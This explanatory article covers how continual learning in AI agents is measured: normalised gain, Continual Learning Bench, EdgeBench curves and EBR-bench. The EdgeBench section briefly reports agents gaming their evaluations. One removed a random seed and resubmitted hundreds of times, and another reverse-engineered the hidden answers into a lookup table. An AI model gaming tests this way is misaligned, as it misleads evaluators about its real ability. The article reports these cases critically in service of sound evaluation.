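Both runs include the same task, so a hard task lowers both rewards and has little effect on the difference between them. Rewards alone would mix learning with starting skill. In the poker stream, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over 120 hands, even though it was reset after every hand. The best GPT-5.4 system with a memory won 144. A ranking by reward would place a copy of Sonnet 4.6 that learns nothing above every GPT-5.4 system that can learn. The large effect of general skill also suggests that the poker stream only partly meets the headroom criterion.

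Raw gains are hard to compare across streams because each stream has its own scale. Over N tasks, the total gain is N × (stateful mean − stateless mean). The largest total the system could have reached is N × (maximum − stateless mean), where the part in brackets is its headroom. Dividing the first by the second removes N:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

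Education researchers used this formula earlier, for instance to compare physics courses. Here are three invented systems on a stream with a maximum of 1:

| System | Stateless mean | Stateful mean | Gain | Headroom | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 25% |
| D | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 20% |
| E | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 40% |

System D scores higher without experience (0.70) than System C does with it (0.55). But D learned less, both in raw gain and as a share of what it had left to learn. D is the better choice for a short job. For a long job, the choice would also depend on whether C keeps improving.

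System E has the highest normalised gain but the smallest improvement. Its headroom is so small that a slight error in its stateless mean changes the normalised gain a lot. If that mean were 0.94, the normalised gain would be 50%, and if it were 0.96, it would be 25%. Errors of the same size in System C's stateless mean would only move its normalised gain to about 24% or 26%.

Normalised gain also depends on the maximum score. In the database stream, no learner could reach 100%, because that would require answering every question correctly, including the first, without any exploratory queries. Asawa and colleagues estimated the maximum by simulating an expert player for poker and an ideal forecaster for the disease studies. If either estimate is too low, every normalised gain above zero in that stream comes out too high.

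A weak system can gain a lot and remain weak, so Asawa recommends reading gain together with reward and cost. For reward, the benchmark has a second normalised score that uses a fixed reference, the stateless score of GPT-5.4, instead of the system's own stateless mean.

### Results at launch

The launch results cover 12 combinations of model and memory system, nearly all with five runs per stream. The highest average normalised gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain retained context, which keeps the whole conversation until the context window is full.

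The table compares it with four other systems. Claude Code also keeps one long conversation, but summarises it when it grows too long. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a list of strategies after each task. The gains for single streams are calculated from the published rewards, gains and maximum scores.

| | Retained context, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Retained context, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
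|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Code repair | 23% | 6% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Disease studies | 7% | −13% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 65% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| **Average gain** | **25.4%** | **23.9%** | **20.1%** | **20.2%** | **8.6%** |
| Normalised reward | 22.3% | 19.0% | 20.1% | 15.1% | 4.6% |
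| Cost of a full run | $30.40 | $38.60 | $18.40 | $18.30 | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain retained context does better than dedicated memory systems. The comparison with ACE clearly supports this, because ACE cost more than three times as much as retained context with the same model and gained less than half as much. A notepad that the model edits itself also did worse than retained context, with an average gain of 7.8% for GPT-5.4 and 18.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The comparison with Mem0 is less clear, because its average gain and cost are almost the same as those of retained context with GPT-5.4, and its lower reward is within the margin of error.

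Those two systems have equal averages but different profiles. Mem0 gained more on databases and code, while retained context gained more on radio monitoring and sales.

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the 25.4% average. Agents in that stream could save code and notes in a workspace that carried over between tasks, so the system with "plain retained context" had a second memory there. The saved files may explain much of its 71%.

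A stronger or more expensive model did not guarantee more learning either. Claude Opus 4.7 with retained context gained 19.5% for $49.60, while Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% for $7.60.

Later work on the database stream makes dedicated memory look better. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in a version of GitHub Copilot's harness, five times with each type of memory. In one of their systems, a second agent wrote short notes after each question, and in another, that agent could also check its notes against the database.

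| Memory | Correct answers | Queries per question | Total reward (out of 40) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 8.8 | 8.6 | – |
| Full retained context | 61% | 3.0 | 21.4 | 41% |
| Written notes | 70% | 5.6 | 20.0 | 36% |
| Notes checked against the database | 73% | 4.7 | 22.6 | 45% |

The error margins on the three memory systems' rewards overlap, so the data do not establish which system is best. The reward depends on both correct answers and the number of queries used. In the table, the system with written notes answered more questions correctly than the one with full context, but received a slightly lower reward because it used more queries. Someone who cares mainly about correct answers would rank the system with written notes higher.

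The 41% for retained context is also well above the 24% the same model scored at launch. Suresh and colleagues used a different harness and a higher reasoning setting, either of which could explain the difference.

### Splitting gain into plasticity and stability

A total gain reveals little about how a system copes with change. To study this, Asawa and colleagues divide each stream into stretches with steady conditions, which they call variants. The database stream has one variant before the migration and one after it. On the first task of a variant, the system has only its earlier experience to go on. On later tasks, it has also worked under the new conditions. This gives two parts:

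stability part = (share of tasks that open a variant) × (mean gain on them) / headroom

plasticity part = (share of all other tasks) × (mean gain on them) / headroom

The two parts add up to the normalised gain. "Stability" here does not cover whether old skills survive, because measuring that would require going back to the old tasks.

Suppose a system has a stateless mean of 0.20 on the database questions, and so a headroom of 0.80. At question 1 it has no experience and scores 0.20 in both runs. At question 21, outdated notes lead it to a wrong answer, and it scores 0 instead of 0.20. On the other 38 questions it averages 0.60 with its memory and 0.20 without. Then

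stability part = 0.05 × (−0.10) / 0.80 = −0.6%

plasticity part = 0.95 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 47.5%

and the normalised gain is 46.9%. The system failed completely at the migration, yet this cost it less than one percentage point. The stability part is small because few tasks open a variant, so comparing its size with that of the plasticity part is misleading. It is also noisy. In the database stream it depends on a single question per run, because no system can have learned anything before question 1. In poker it depends on the first hand of each of five stages, where the cards matter a great deal.

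With that caution, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest stability part of the launch systems. ACE and GPT-5.4 with retained context had almost none, so nearly all of their gain came after they started working under the new conditions.

The transcripts are more informative than the split. The sales agent, for example, overcorrected after each round of feedback, overfitting to the latest case. It forecast flat sales of about 230 for one bed frame in New York, then a round later forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The flat forecast hardly affected the agent's score, which went from 0.945 to 0.936, because each submission contains 75 forecasts. An evaluator who looked only at rewards would probably have missed the problem.

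The agent that ignored its notes in the disease stream lost most of its reward. It submitted the same survival estimates for 28 of the 36 patient groups and scored 0.005, about what it would have scored by reporting the overall average for every group.

Suresh and colleagues found similar faults in written notes. One note still contained a recommendation to use a table that no longer existed after the migration. Another listed 52.96 as the wrong answer to a question about average prices and 96.23 as the right one, with no explanation of how to get the right answer. Such a note helps if the same question comes up again but is of little use for other questions.

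### Newer models on the same tasks

In late November 2026, the public leaderboard still listed only the 12 launch systems, and the newest model on it was Opus 4.7 from April. The leaderboard's averages differed somewhat from those in the paper. On the leaderboard, retained context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, tied for the highest gain at 24.1%.

Researchers at Meta have tested newer models on the same tasks, arranged differently. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) mixed the six streams together and added 97 simulated conversations with bank customers, for 398 tasks in all. They kept the original order within each stream but gave the agents no labels showing which stream a task came from.

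The study compared three ways of keeping experience. In the first, all tasks shared one retained context. In the second, a router, itself a language model, sorted the tasks into groups, each with its own context. In the third, the router also chose among five kinds of memory for each group. The table gives the normalised gain over a stateless run of the same model, averaged over five runs.

| Model | One shared context | Separate contexts | Separate memories of several kinds |
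|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3% | 30.7% | 38.1% |
| Opus 5 | −2.9% | 19.3% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.9% | 22.9% | 26.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.8% | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Using one shared context, the winning method at launch, gained almost nothing here and was the most expensive. With Opus 5, a run cost $914 with one shared context, $317 with the router and several kinds of memory, and $162 with no memory. The success of retained context at launch thus seems to have depended on having one kind of work at a time.

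Philip and colleagues attribute the poor result to unrelated experience in the same history, but some of the shared context's disadvantage may come from lost lessons. It could hold only 100,000 tokens for all 398 tasks, while each separate context could hold 100,000 tokens of its own, so the shared context had to drop old material sooner. A test with a larger shared context would help to tell these explanations apart.

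### When the reset copy does badly

A system that performs poorly can still have a high gain if its stateless copy does even worse. The clearest example is Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad in the disease stream. Its total reward was −0.78, the lowest of all 12 systems. A negative reward means that its estimates were worse than reporting each study's overall average. But its stateless copy scored −1.58, so the system had the highest gain in the stream, 0.80, or 16.5% of its headroom. GPT-5.4 with retained context made the best estimates, with a total reward of 0.96, but its gain was slightly below zero.

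The notepad did help Sonnet 4.6, but the positive gain does not mean that Sonnet 4.6 understood the disease better than the other systems.

Something similar happens in the database stream, where a wrong answer scores zero even if it is nearly right. Asawa and colleagues note that the stateless copy of their top-ranked system often scored zero there, and that the gain comes largely from avoiding such failures. That can be real learning, if the experienced copy succeeds because it knows the tables. But the stateless copy could also fail for a trivial reason, such as an unfamiliar answer format. The experienced copy would learn the format on the first question and show a large gain on all the others.

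An evaluator can check for this by separating the gain from extra correct answers and the gain from saved queries. In Suresh and colleagues' results, retaining the full context raised the total reward by 12.8 points. Roughly 5 points came from using fewer queries to reach the same number of correct answers, and nearly 8 came from additional correct answers. The next step would be to read some of the failed stateless attempts to see why they failed.

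Chance affects the stateless score too. At launch, each system had only one stateless run per stream. In the published single-stream results, the error margins for gain are identical to those for reward, so they seem to leave out uncertainty in the stateless run. That uncertainty is not negligible. In the database stream, GPT-5.4 ran with four memory systems. Resetting should have made them much alike, but the reset versions' total scores ranged from 4.3 to 6.0. Mem0's gain was 4.6 points higher than that of retained context, and 1.2 of those points came from its lower stateless score. Philip and colleagues avoided this weakness by repeating the stateless run in all five of their runs.

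### Giving both copies the same resources

The comparison is fair only if both copies have the same budget. In the database stream, each copy gets 15 queries per question. But in the best system of Suresh and colleagues, the second agent runs its own queries after each question to check the notes. Those queries don't count towards the 15, and the reported cost leaves out the second agent's work. This may be acceptable in a product, where the checking happens in the background and users don't have to wait for it. But the gain then includes the benefit of extra database access as well as the benefit of learning. The evaluator could count all queries, or give the stateless copy the same number of extra ones.

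Even just keeping earlier tasks in context uses more resources, because the model has to process a longer history for each new task. In *Measure Learning at Steady State*, Bajaj (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna 174 questions about a database of Formula 1 results and scored accuracy, queries and cost separately. The first row below shows one of three similar baseline runs.

| | Correct answers | Queries per question | Cost |
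|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation for each question | 65 | 4.8 | $4.55 |
| One continuing conversation | 74 | 1.1 | $9.92 |

Accuracy improved slightly and the number of queries fell sharply, but the cost more than doubled. Bajaj argues that a single gain score cannot represent all three results. The continuing conversation was cheaper early on, so a short test would have missed the rise in cost. Summarising the conversation whenever it grew too long raised the cost further, to $12.73. Bajaj ran the continuing conversation only once per model, so the accuracy result is less certain than the large drop in queries, which also appeared with a second model.

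The two copies should also have the same information, and neither should be able to look up the answers. Philip and colleagues found that version 1.0 of the benchmark made answers available in the code stream. The agent's workspace contained the repository's history, including later fixes, and the official tests were in place before the agent began. Both copies had this access, so some of the advantage cancels out. But a stateful agent that discovered the fixes during one task could have gone straight to them in the next, and the benchmark would have counted this as learning. Nobody knows whether any of the launch systems did so. Philip and colleagues closed the leak and also reset the workspace in the sales stream, so their results for these two streams are not directly comparable with the launch results.

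The right control depends on the decision the evaluator has to make. In the workplace simulation reported in *SCLATE*, every memory setup did better than the same harness without memory, but an added memory system did worse than the harness's built-in memory in 11 of 50 cases. A buyer who already has the built-in memory needs the comparison against it. For some purposes, the best control is a copy that has had some practice, but less than the system being tested.

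### Systems that change their weights

All of the launch systems learned through context or external memory, and none updated its weights, so the finding that plain context does well applies only to comparisons among such methods. Asawa expects weight updates to matter more in the long run and says the team wants to add systems that use them. The team also plans longer streams of tasks. Asawa leaves open whether plain context would do worse, or weight updates better, over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

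A small experiment on another benchmark suggests that where a lesson is stored can affect performance. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes an agent that plays text-based household games and writes summaries as it goes. With the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, the agent succeeded in 51.4% of games without using the summaries for learning. Adding the summaries to its context lowered this to 49.3%, while training a small set of additional weights on the same text raised it to 54.3%. The differences are only a few points, and the experiment doesn't show how well such updates would work over a long and changing stream.

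The gain formula applies to these systems unchanged. For the stateless run, however, the evaluator has to restore the original weights before every task, which outsiders cannot do with a product like Composer.

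## Reading the learning curve: speed, ceiling and the effect of averaging

A gain is one number for a whole run, so it does not show when the learning happened. A system that learns everything useful on its second task can have the same gain as one that improves a little on every task until the last. An evaluator tells them apart by plotting a learning curve, with score on the vertical axis and experience on the horizontal axis.

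### Numbers that summarise a curve

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, collected most of the numbers that researchers still use to compare such curves. Their survey compares agents that have practised on other tasks with agents that start from scratch, but the numbers work for any two curves:

- **Starting advantage** ("jumpstart" in the survey) is the difference between two systems' scores before either has learned from the tasks at hand.
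- **Final level** ("asymptotic performance") is the score at which a curve levels off. Evaluators often report the last score of the run instead, which is too low if the curve is still rising.
- **Time to a threshold** is the amount of experience a system needs to reach a chosen score.
- **Area under the curve** ("total reward") adds up all the scores along the way. The total gain on Continual Learning Bench is the area between the stateful curve and the stateless one.

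Learning speed often means the slope of the learning curve, which is the change in score per unit of experience. A curve's slope varies from point to point, so a reported slope means little unless the evaluator states the interval.

These numbers can disagree about which of two systems is better. The success rates below are invented.

| Tasks | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 50% | 30% |
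| 21–40 | 58% | 42% |
| 41–60 | 60% | 56% |
| 61–80 | 60% | 70% |
| 81–100 | 60% | 80% |

System F starts 20 points ahead, but System G reaches a higher final level. F reaches 55% first but never reaches 70%, so the ranking by time to a threshold depends on the threshold.

The curves cross at around task 60, after which G has the higher success rate. F still has the larger area under its curve at the end, because it has solved 57.6 tasks on average and G only 55.6. F is therefore the better choice for 100 tasks. If both stay at their last success rate, G catches up in total tasks solved at task 110 and is clearly the better choice for 200.

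### What belongs on the horizontal axis

The ranking can also change with the unit used to measure experience. Suppose System F costs $1 per task and System G costs $2, because G rereads a long file of notes each time. When success rate is plotted against money spent, G overtakes F only after about $120. G never catches up in the total number of tasks solved for a given sum. Even at its best, G costs $2.50 per solved task, while F at its best costs $1.67.

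The number of tasks is the natural unit for measuring how much experience a system needs, but it doesn't show how much work went into each task. Hours matter to someone waiting for a result, but they also depend on how fast the provider's servers respond and how often they fail. Counting tokens removes the effect of server speed, although a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. Buyers usually care about money, but a curve drawn against it goes out of date when prices change.

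Bajaj's continuing conversation cut the number of database queries but more than doubled the cost, so it would look excellent on one of these axes and poor on another. An evaluator who records tasks, hours, tokens and cost during the run can draw all four curves later.

### EdgeBench: at least twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, tracks learning over hours. The benchmark has 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours. Human experts took an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the team recorded their time. The analysis draws on about 38,000 hours of interaction between agents and tasks.

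The agent can test its work locally as often as it likes. It can also submit a version to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, error messages or comments. The harness also scores the current work at fixed intervals, without showing the agent the result. The curve records the best score so far, so it cannot show forgetting, because it doesn't fall when the agent's newest version is worse than an older one.

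Zhu and colleagues ran five models on every task, three times each. They averaged each model's curves over all 134 tasks and fitted this formula, which they call a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time worked, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time at which the score is half the ceiling. A larger β means most of the rise happens within a narrower range of times. For Claude Opus 4.8 after two hours, the formula gives 55 / (1 + (0.8/2)^0.93) = 38.6, and the measured score was 39.0.

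| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 12 hours | Fitted ceiling | Hours to half the ceiling | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

GLM-5.1 has the highest fitted ceiling of the five, although it was 14 points behind Opus 4.8 when the runs ended. If both fits held indefinitely, GLM-5.1 would overtake Opus 4.8 after about two weeks of continuous work on each task, but small errors in the fits would change that estimate greatly. Zhu and colleagues warn that the ceiling describes the period they fitted and is not necessarily an absolute limit.

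The time a model takes to reach half its ceiling is not a fair measure of speed either, because the ceilings differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reaches its halfway point as quickly as GPT-5.5, but that point is 17 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 30 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1 takes five times as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro to get halfway, but scores higher after two hours.

The log-sigmoid gets its name from its S-shape on a logarithmic time axis, where one hour to two takes up as much space as six hours to twelve. All five values of β are below 1, so in ordinary hours each curve rises fastest at the very start and slows down from then on, with no S-shape. Opus 4.8 added only 12.3 points in the last ten hours.

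### How much the close fit establishes

R-squared, the share of the variation in the averaged scores that the formula accounts for, averages 0.998 across the five models. The formula also fits longer runs closely, with an R-squared of at least 0.993 for 80 tasks over 28 hours and for 18 tasks over 72 hours.

Such a high value is less impressive for an average of best-so-far scores than for most data, because the average is smooth and almost always rises. Zhu and colleagues tried three other S-shaped formulas, each with three adjustable numbers. Their typical errors were 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line on the logarithmic axis did clearly worse, but even its typical error was only 0.717 points. The data support a curve that rises and levels off, but the team concedes that fit alone is not enough to choose the log-sigmoid over similar formulas.

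Forecasting is a harder test of the formula. Zhu and colleagues fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest, with a typical error below one point for every model. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether to pay for a longer run. However, there was little left to predict, because the models' averages rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between hour 6 and hour 12.

Their reason for preferring the log-sigmoid is a theory of how agents make progress. They treat a task as many small units of score, such as passing one test or proving one lemma. Each unit that an agent has won makes related units easier to win, much as a program that runs at all makes later debugging possible. If x is the share of the attainable score won so far, progress depends both on x, which the agent can build on, and on 1 − x, which is still available:

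dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at the start, when there is little to build on, and near the end, when little remains to be learned. Time enters as a logarithm because Zhu and colleagues assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount an agent has to search through. Solving the equation gives the fitted formula.

For the average over many tasks to follow the same formula, the theory also requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and speeds. Otherwise, as the team acknowledges, the average may still be a smooth S-curve, but its midpoint and slope partly reflect the mix of tasks in the benchmark.

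### A smooth average of uneven curves

An average learning curve can be smooth even if every curve in it is a single jump. For example, an agent might score 0 on each of five tasks until it finds the key idea for that task, and 100 afterwards. If it finds the five ideas after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours, the average is 20 after one hour, 40 after two, 60 after three, 80 after five and 100 after eight, although no task ever has a score between 0 and 100. With a hundred such tasks, the steps would be too small to see, and the agent would appear to learn steadily.

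Averaging sudden jumps can produce the EdgeBench formula. Suppose that the score on each task rises in a single jump, and that the jump times follow a log-logistic distribution, so the share of tasks on which the jump has happened by time t is 1 / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β). The average then follows the log-sigmoid exactly, even though no agent improves gradually on any task. A perfect fit to the average is therefore compatible with either gradual learning on every task or sudden breakthroughs at scattered times.

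The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that a learning curve averaged over a group need not have the shape of any member's curve. In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort applied this warning to the "power law of practice", the widely accepted rule that people's relative progress slows as they practise. They found that an exponential curve, on which each trial brings the same share of the remaining improvement, fitted individual learners better. Averaging had favoured the power law because, once quick learners have finished improving, the slow ones determine the rest of the average curve, so it slows down more than any one person does.

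In EdgeBench, the fit gets steadily worse as the average covers fewer tasks. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), the web page for the project, describes single-task curves that climb gradually, curves that rise early and then level off, and curves that stay flat until a late breakthrough. The published scores for single tasks contain all of these:

| Task | Model | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h | 10 h | 12 h |
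|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a source of groundwater pollution | Opus 4.8 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 48.4 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 20.1 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Write a compiler for a new language | Opus 4.8 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 60.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| Order 1,000 items to minimise an unknown cost | GLM-5.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 23.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 33.2 |

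On the pollution task, GPT-5.5 leads for the first eight hours, but Opus 4.8 finishes ten points ahead. On the compiler task, Opus 4.8 makes no progress after hour 4. Neither pattern appears in the averaged curves, where Opus 4.8 leads at every time shown and keeps improving throughout. Each row is an average of up to three runs, so single runs are probably even more uneven.

One run that Zhu and colleagues traced in detail shows where the jumps come from. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the first detected gravitational-wave signal from raw measurements. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. The biggest rise came between hours 4 and 5, when the agent calibrated its model of the two merging black holes. Its score on that part of the task, which counts for 30% of the total, rose from 64 to 89. This explains nearly all of the rise in the total score from 52.3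 to 59.7. A task with a few heavily weighted parts will produce jumps like this even if the agent works steadily.

An average over many tasks is a reasonable basis for a budget that covers many tasks, but a poor guide to a decision about one task, such as whether to stop an agent that has made no progress for three hours. For example, GLM-5.1's score on the ordering task barely moved between hours 2 and 4 but had risen more than tenfold by hour 6.

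### Learning or continued search

A best-so-far curve also rises for an agent that learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. While building EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues caught an agent exploiting this in NetHack, a dungeon game with a large element of chance. The agent removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more, then submitted 311 times. Its best score was 1,501, and its mean score was 484. The team later revised or dropped the tasks where it found such tricks.

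To separate learning from repeated attempts, Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways. In one, the agent worked for 12 hours without interruption. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and kept the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement.

The 6.9-point difference still includes effects other than learning. A restart deletes the agent's unfinished work as well as everything it has learned, so no two-hour attempt can produce a program that takes five hours to write, even if the agent has nothing to learn.

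Another of the team's experiments used 14 tasks to compare one continuing session with a "Ralph loop", which starts a fresh agent at least every two hours but keeps the files and a written progress report. GPT-5.5 scored 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 in the continuing session, while GPT-5.4 scored 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 in the continuing session. Losing the conversation did no visible harm, so most of the advantage of continuous work may come from the files and the report. This experiment can be compared only loosely with the restart experiment, because the models and tasks differ.

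A further control could separate the effect of the half-finished work from the effect of the report. One fresh agent would get only the work, and another would get only the report. If the agent with the report did much better than an agent with neither, the first six hours would have produced knowledge as well as code.

Even then, the knowledge might be of little use elsewhere, because an agent can use feedback to learn only the answers to the test. On an early version of a task about simulating the flow behind a cylinder, an agent made more than 400 submissions and used the error reported for each case to work out the hidden answers. It put them in a lookup table and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission with a real physical model scored 0.165.

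### Learning speed across model generations

Zhu and colleagues also compared models released between September 2025 and May 2026. They chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points on average, and defined learning speed as the number of points gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, which was seven months older. A line through the two best models at each date shows learning speed doubling roughly every three months.

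The similar first attempts rule out the possibility that newer models just started higher. More frequent submissions do not explain the trend either, since the number of submissions changed unevenly between models. A larger share of the later models' submissions improved on the model's previous best.

However, the team did not report the restart control for each generation, so the measure mixes learning with skill. A model that writes better code will make more successful changes in two hours even if it learns nothing from the judge's feedback. A first attempt does not show all of that skill, especially on tasks so hard that every first attempt scores near 7. Because the unit is hours, a model that simply runs faster also appears to learn faster. The doubling cannot continue for long on this scale, because a system that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points.

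The finding shows that newer agents got much more out of two hours on these tasks. An evaluator could find out how much of that is learning by giving each generation the same number of attempts with and without feedback, then comparing the difference across generations.

### Online accuracy and repeated labels

Many benchmarks score each task in a stream before the system learns from it, a method known as test-then-learn. In its usual form, the system sees the correct label after each answer. Online accuracy is the share of correct answers so far:

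A(n) = (correct answers among the first n items) / n

Online accuracy responds slowly to improvement because it still includes the early failures. System G has an online accuracy of 55.6% after 100 tasks, although it solves 80% of the latest ones. Accuracy over the last 20 tasks would better reflect its current level.

A more serious problem arises when neighbouring items share the same label. A set of holiday photographs might contain ten pictures of a dog, then ten of a beach, then ten of a church. A program that ignores the pictures and repeats the last correct label gets nine out of every ten right. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) showed that such blind classifiers could reach very high online accuracy, and that existing learning methods also scored well while retaining little useful information. It proposed testing on items slightly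 later in the stream, where the labels are no longer linked to the most recent ones.

A language agent can benefit in the same way. If an outage produces forty support tickets in a row with the same solution, an agent that copies its last successful reply will have a steep learning curve. Subtracting the stateless score does not remove the effect, because the reset copy has no last reply to repeat. Copying is a sensible way to handle an outage, but its success there is little evidence of how the agent will handle a different problem. Evaluators can easily check for the effect by scoring a rule that always repeats the last correct answer and plotting its curve next to the agent's.

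### Counting actions, and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, measures experience in single actions. The non-profit that runs it tested about 500 members of the public. On each level, it scores AI systems against the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, so a system can score well by reasoning for a long time and taking few actions.

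According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% in that harness and cost $17,332. In the standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, it scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. At a low reasoning setting, it scored 98.0% in the first harness and 17.5% in the standard one.

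The harness matters in EdgeBench too, though less. On 42 of its tasks, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 either 200,000 or 1 million tokens of context before the harness summarised the conversation. The longer context raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve, so the agent gained an early lead that did not grow. In the main comparison, Opus 4.8 mostly ran with the longer context and GPT-5.5 with 256,000 tokens. Opus 4.8 finished 2.9 points ahead, and the difference in context alone could explain that lead.

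## Comparing practice by AI systems with practice by people

An AI system's learning curve is easier to judge when people have practised the same task under similar conditions. A gain of three points over ten attempts is poor if human beginners gain ten points from the same practice, but good if they gain nothing. The research group Epoch AI set up such a comparison in 2026 with EBR-bench, a benchmark based on a board game.

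When the test launched in July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models' scores did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. Before the end of the year, Epoch found three models that learned almost as much as people. By then it had also revised the test three times, so better models may explain only part of the change.

### An obscure game with 21 objectives

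In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives, almost entirely by playing cards. Epoch wanted a game at which AI systems would start out weak but could plausibly improve. Models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game in training. The game also needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision can't explain a low score. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part that Epoch uses, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

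Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's main page, describes the current rules. One playthrough covers the first five days of a 20-to-25-day campaign. The agent can complete up to 21 objectives, including missions, rewards and notable story events. The agent does not receive a list of these objectives, so it has to discover what counts.

A standard run has ten playthroughs. The first eight are for learning and the last two are scored, and the agent has this information from the start. Its result is the better of the two scores. It can look up cards, read the rulebook, and keep notes in a folder. When its context grows too long, the harness condenses the context into a summary, a step called compaction. After that, the notes are the agent's only dependable way to keep specific facts.

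### Flat curves in July

Epoch launched the benchmark with results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None improved visibly with practice, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The agents' main tactical weakness was managing "fatigue", the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so a careless player has less time to complete objectives.

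| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert person | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

With a deck of 24 cards and f points of fatigue per round, these figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

One would expect this if each round used up one card in addition to those lost to fatigue. By this formula, an agent that cut its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.1 would get almost four more rounds every day. The agents had plenty of chances to notice this over 30 playthroughs.

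An agent can also have very low fatigue without having become more careful, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in some of its later learning playthroughs. It had decided to move on to the scored playthroughs, and from playthrough 21 to 24 it ended each day as fast as it could, in ways that caused no fatigue.

The agents also explored very little. Players build their own deck before they start, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. A coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and one model used the same type in all of them. The older models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

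An agent that doesn't improve may be failing to discover useful lessons, or it may be unable to apply them. To find out which, Epoch gave agents a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested that the agents had trouble applying even good advice. But Epoch later wrote a guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to take, and it had a larger effect. The agents apparently made better use of instructions than of general advice, so an agent whose notes consist of general advice may gain little from them.

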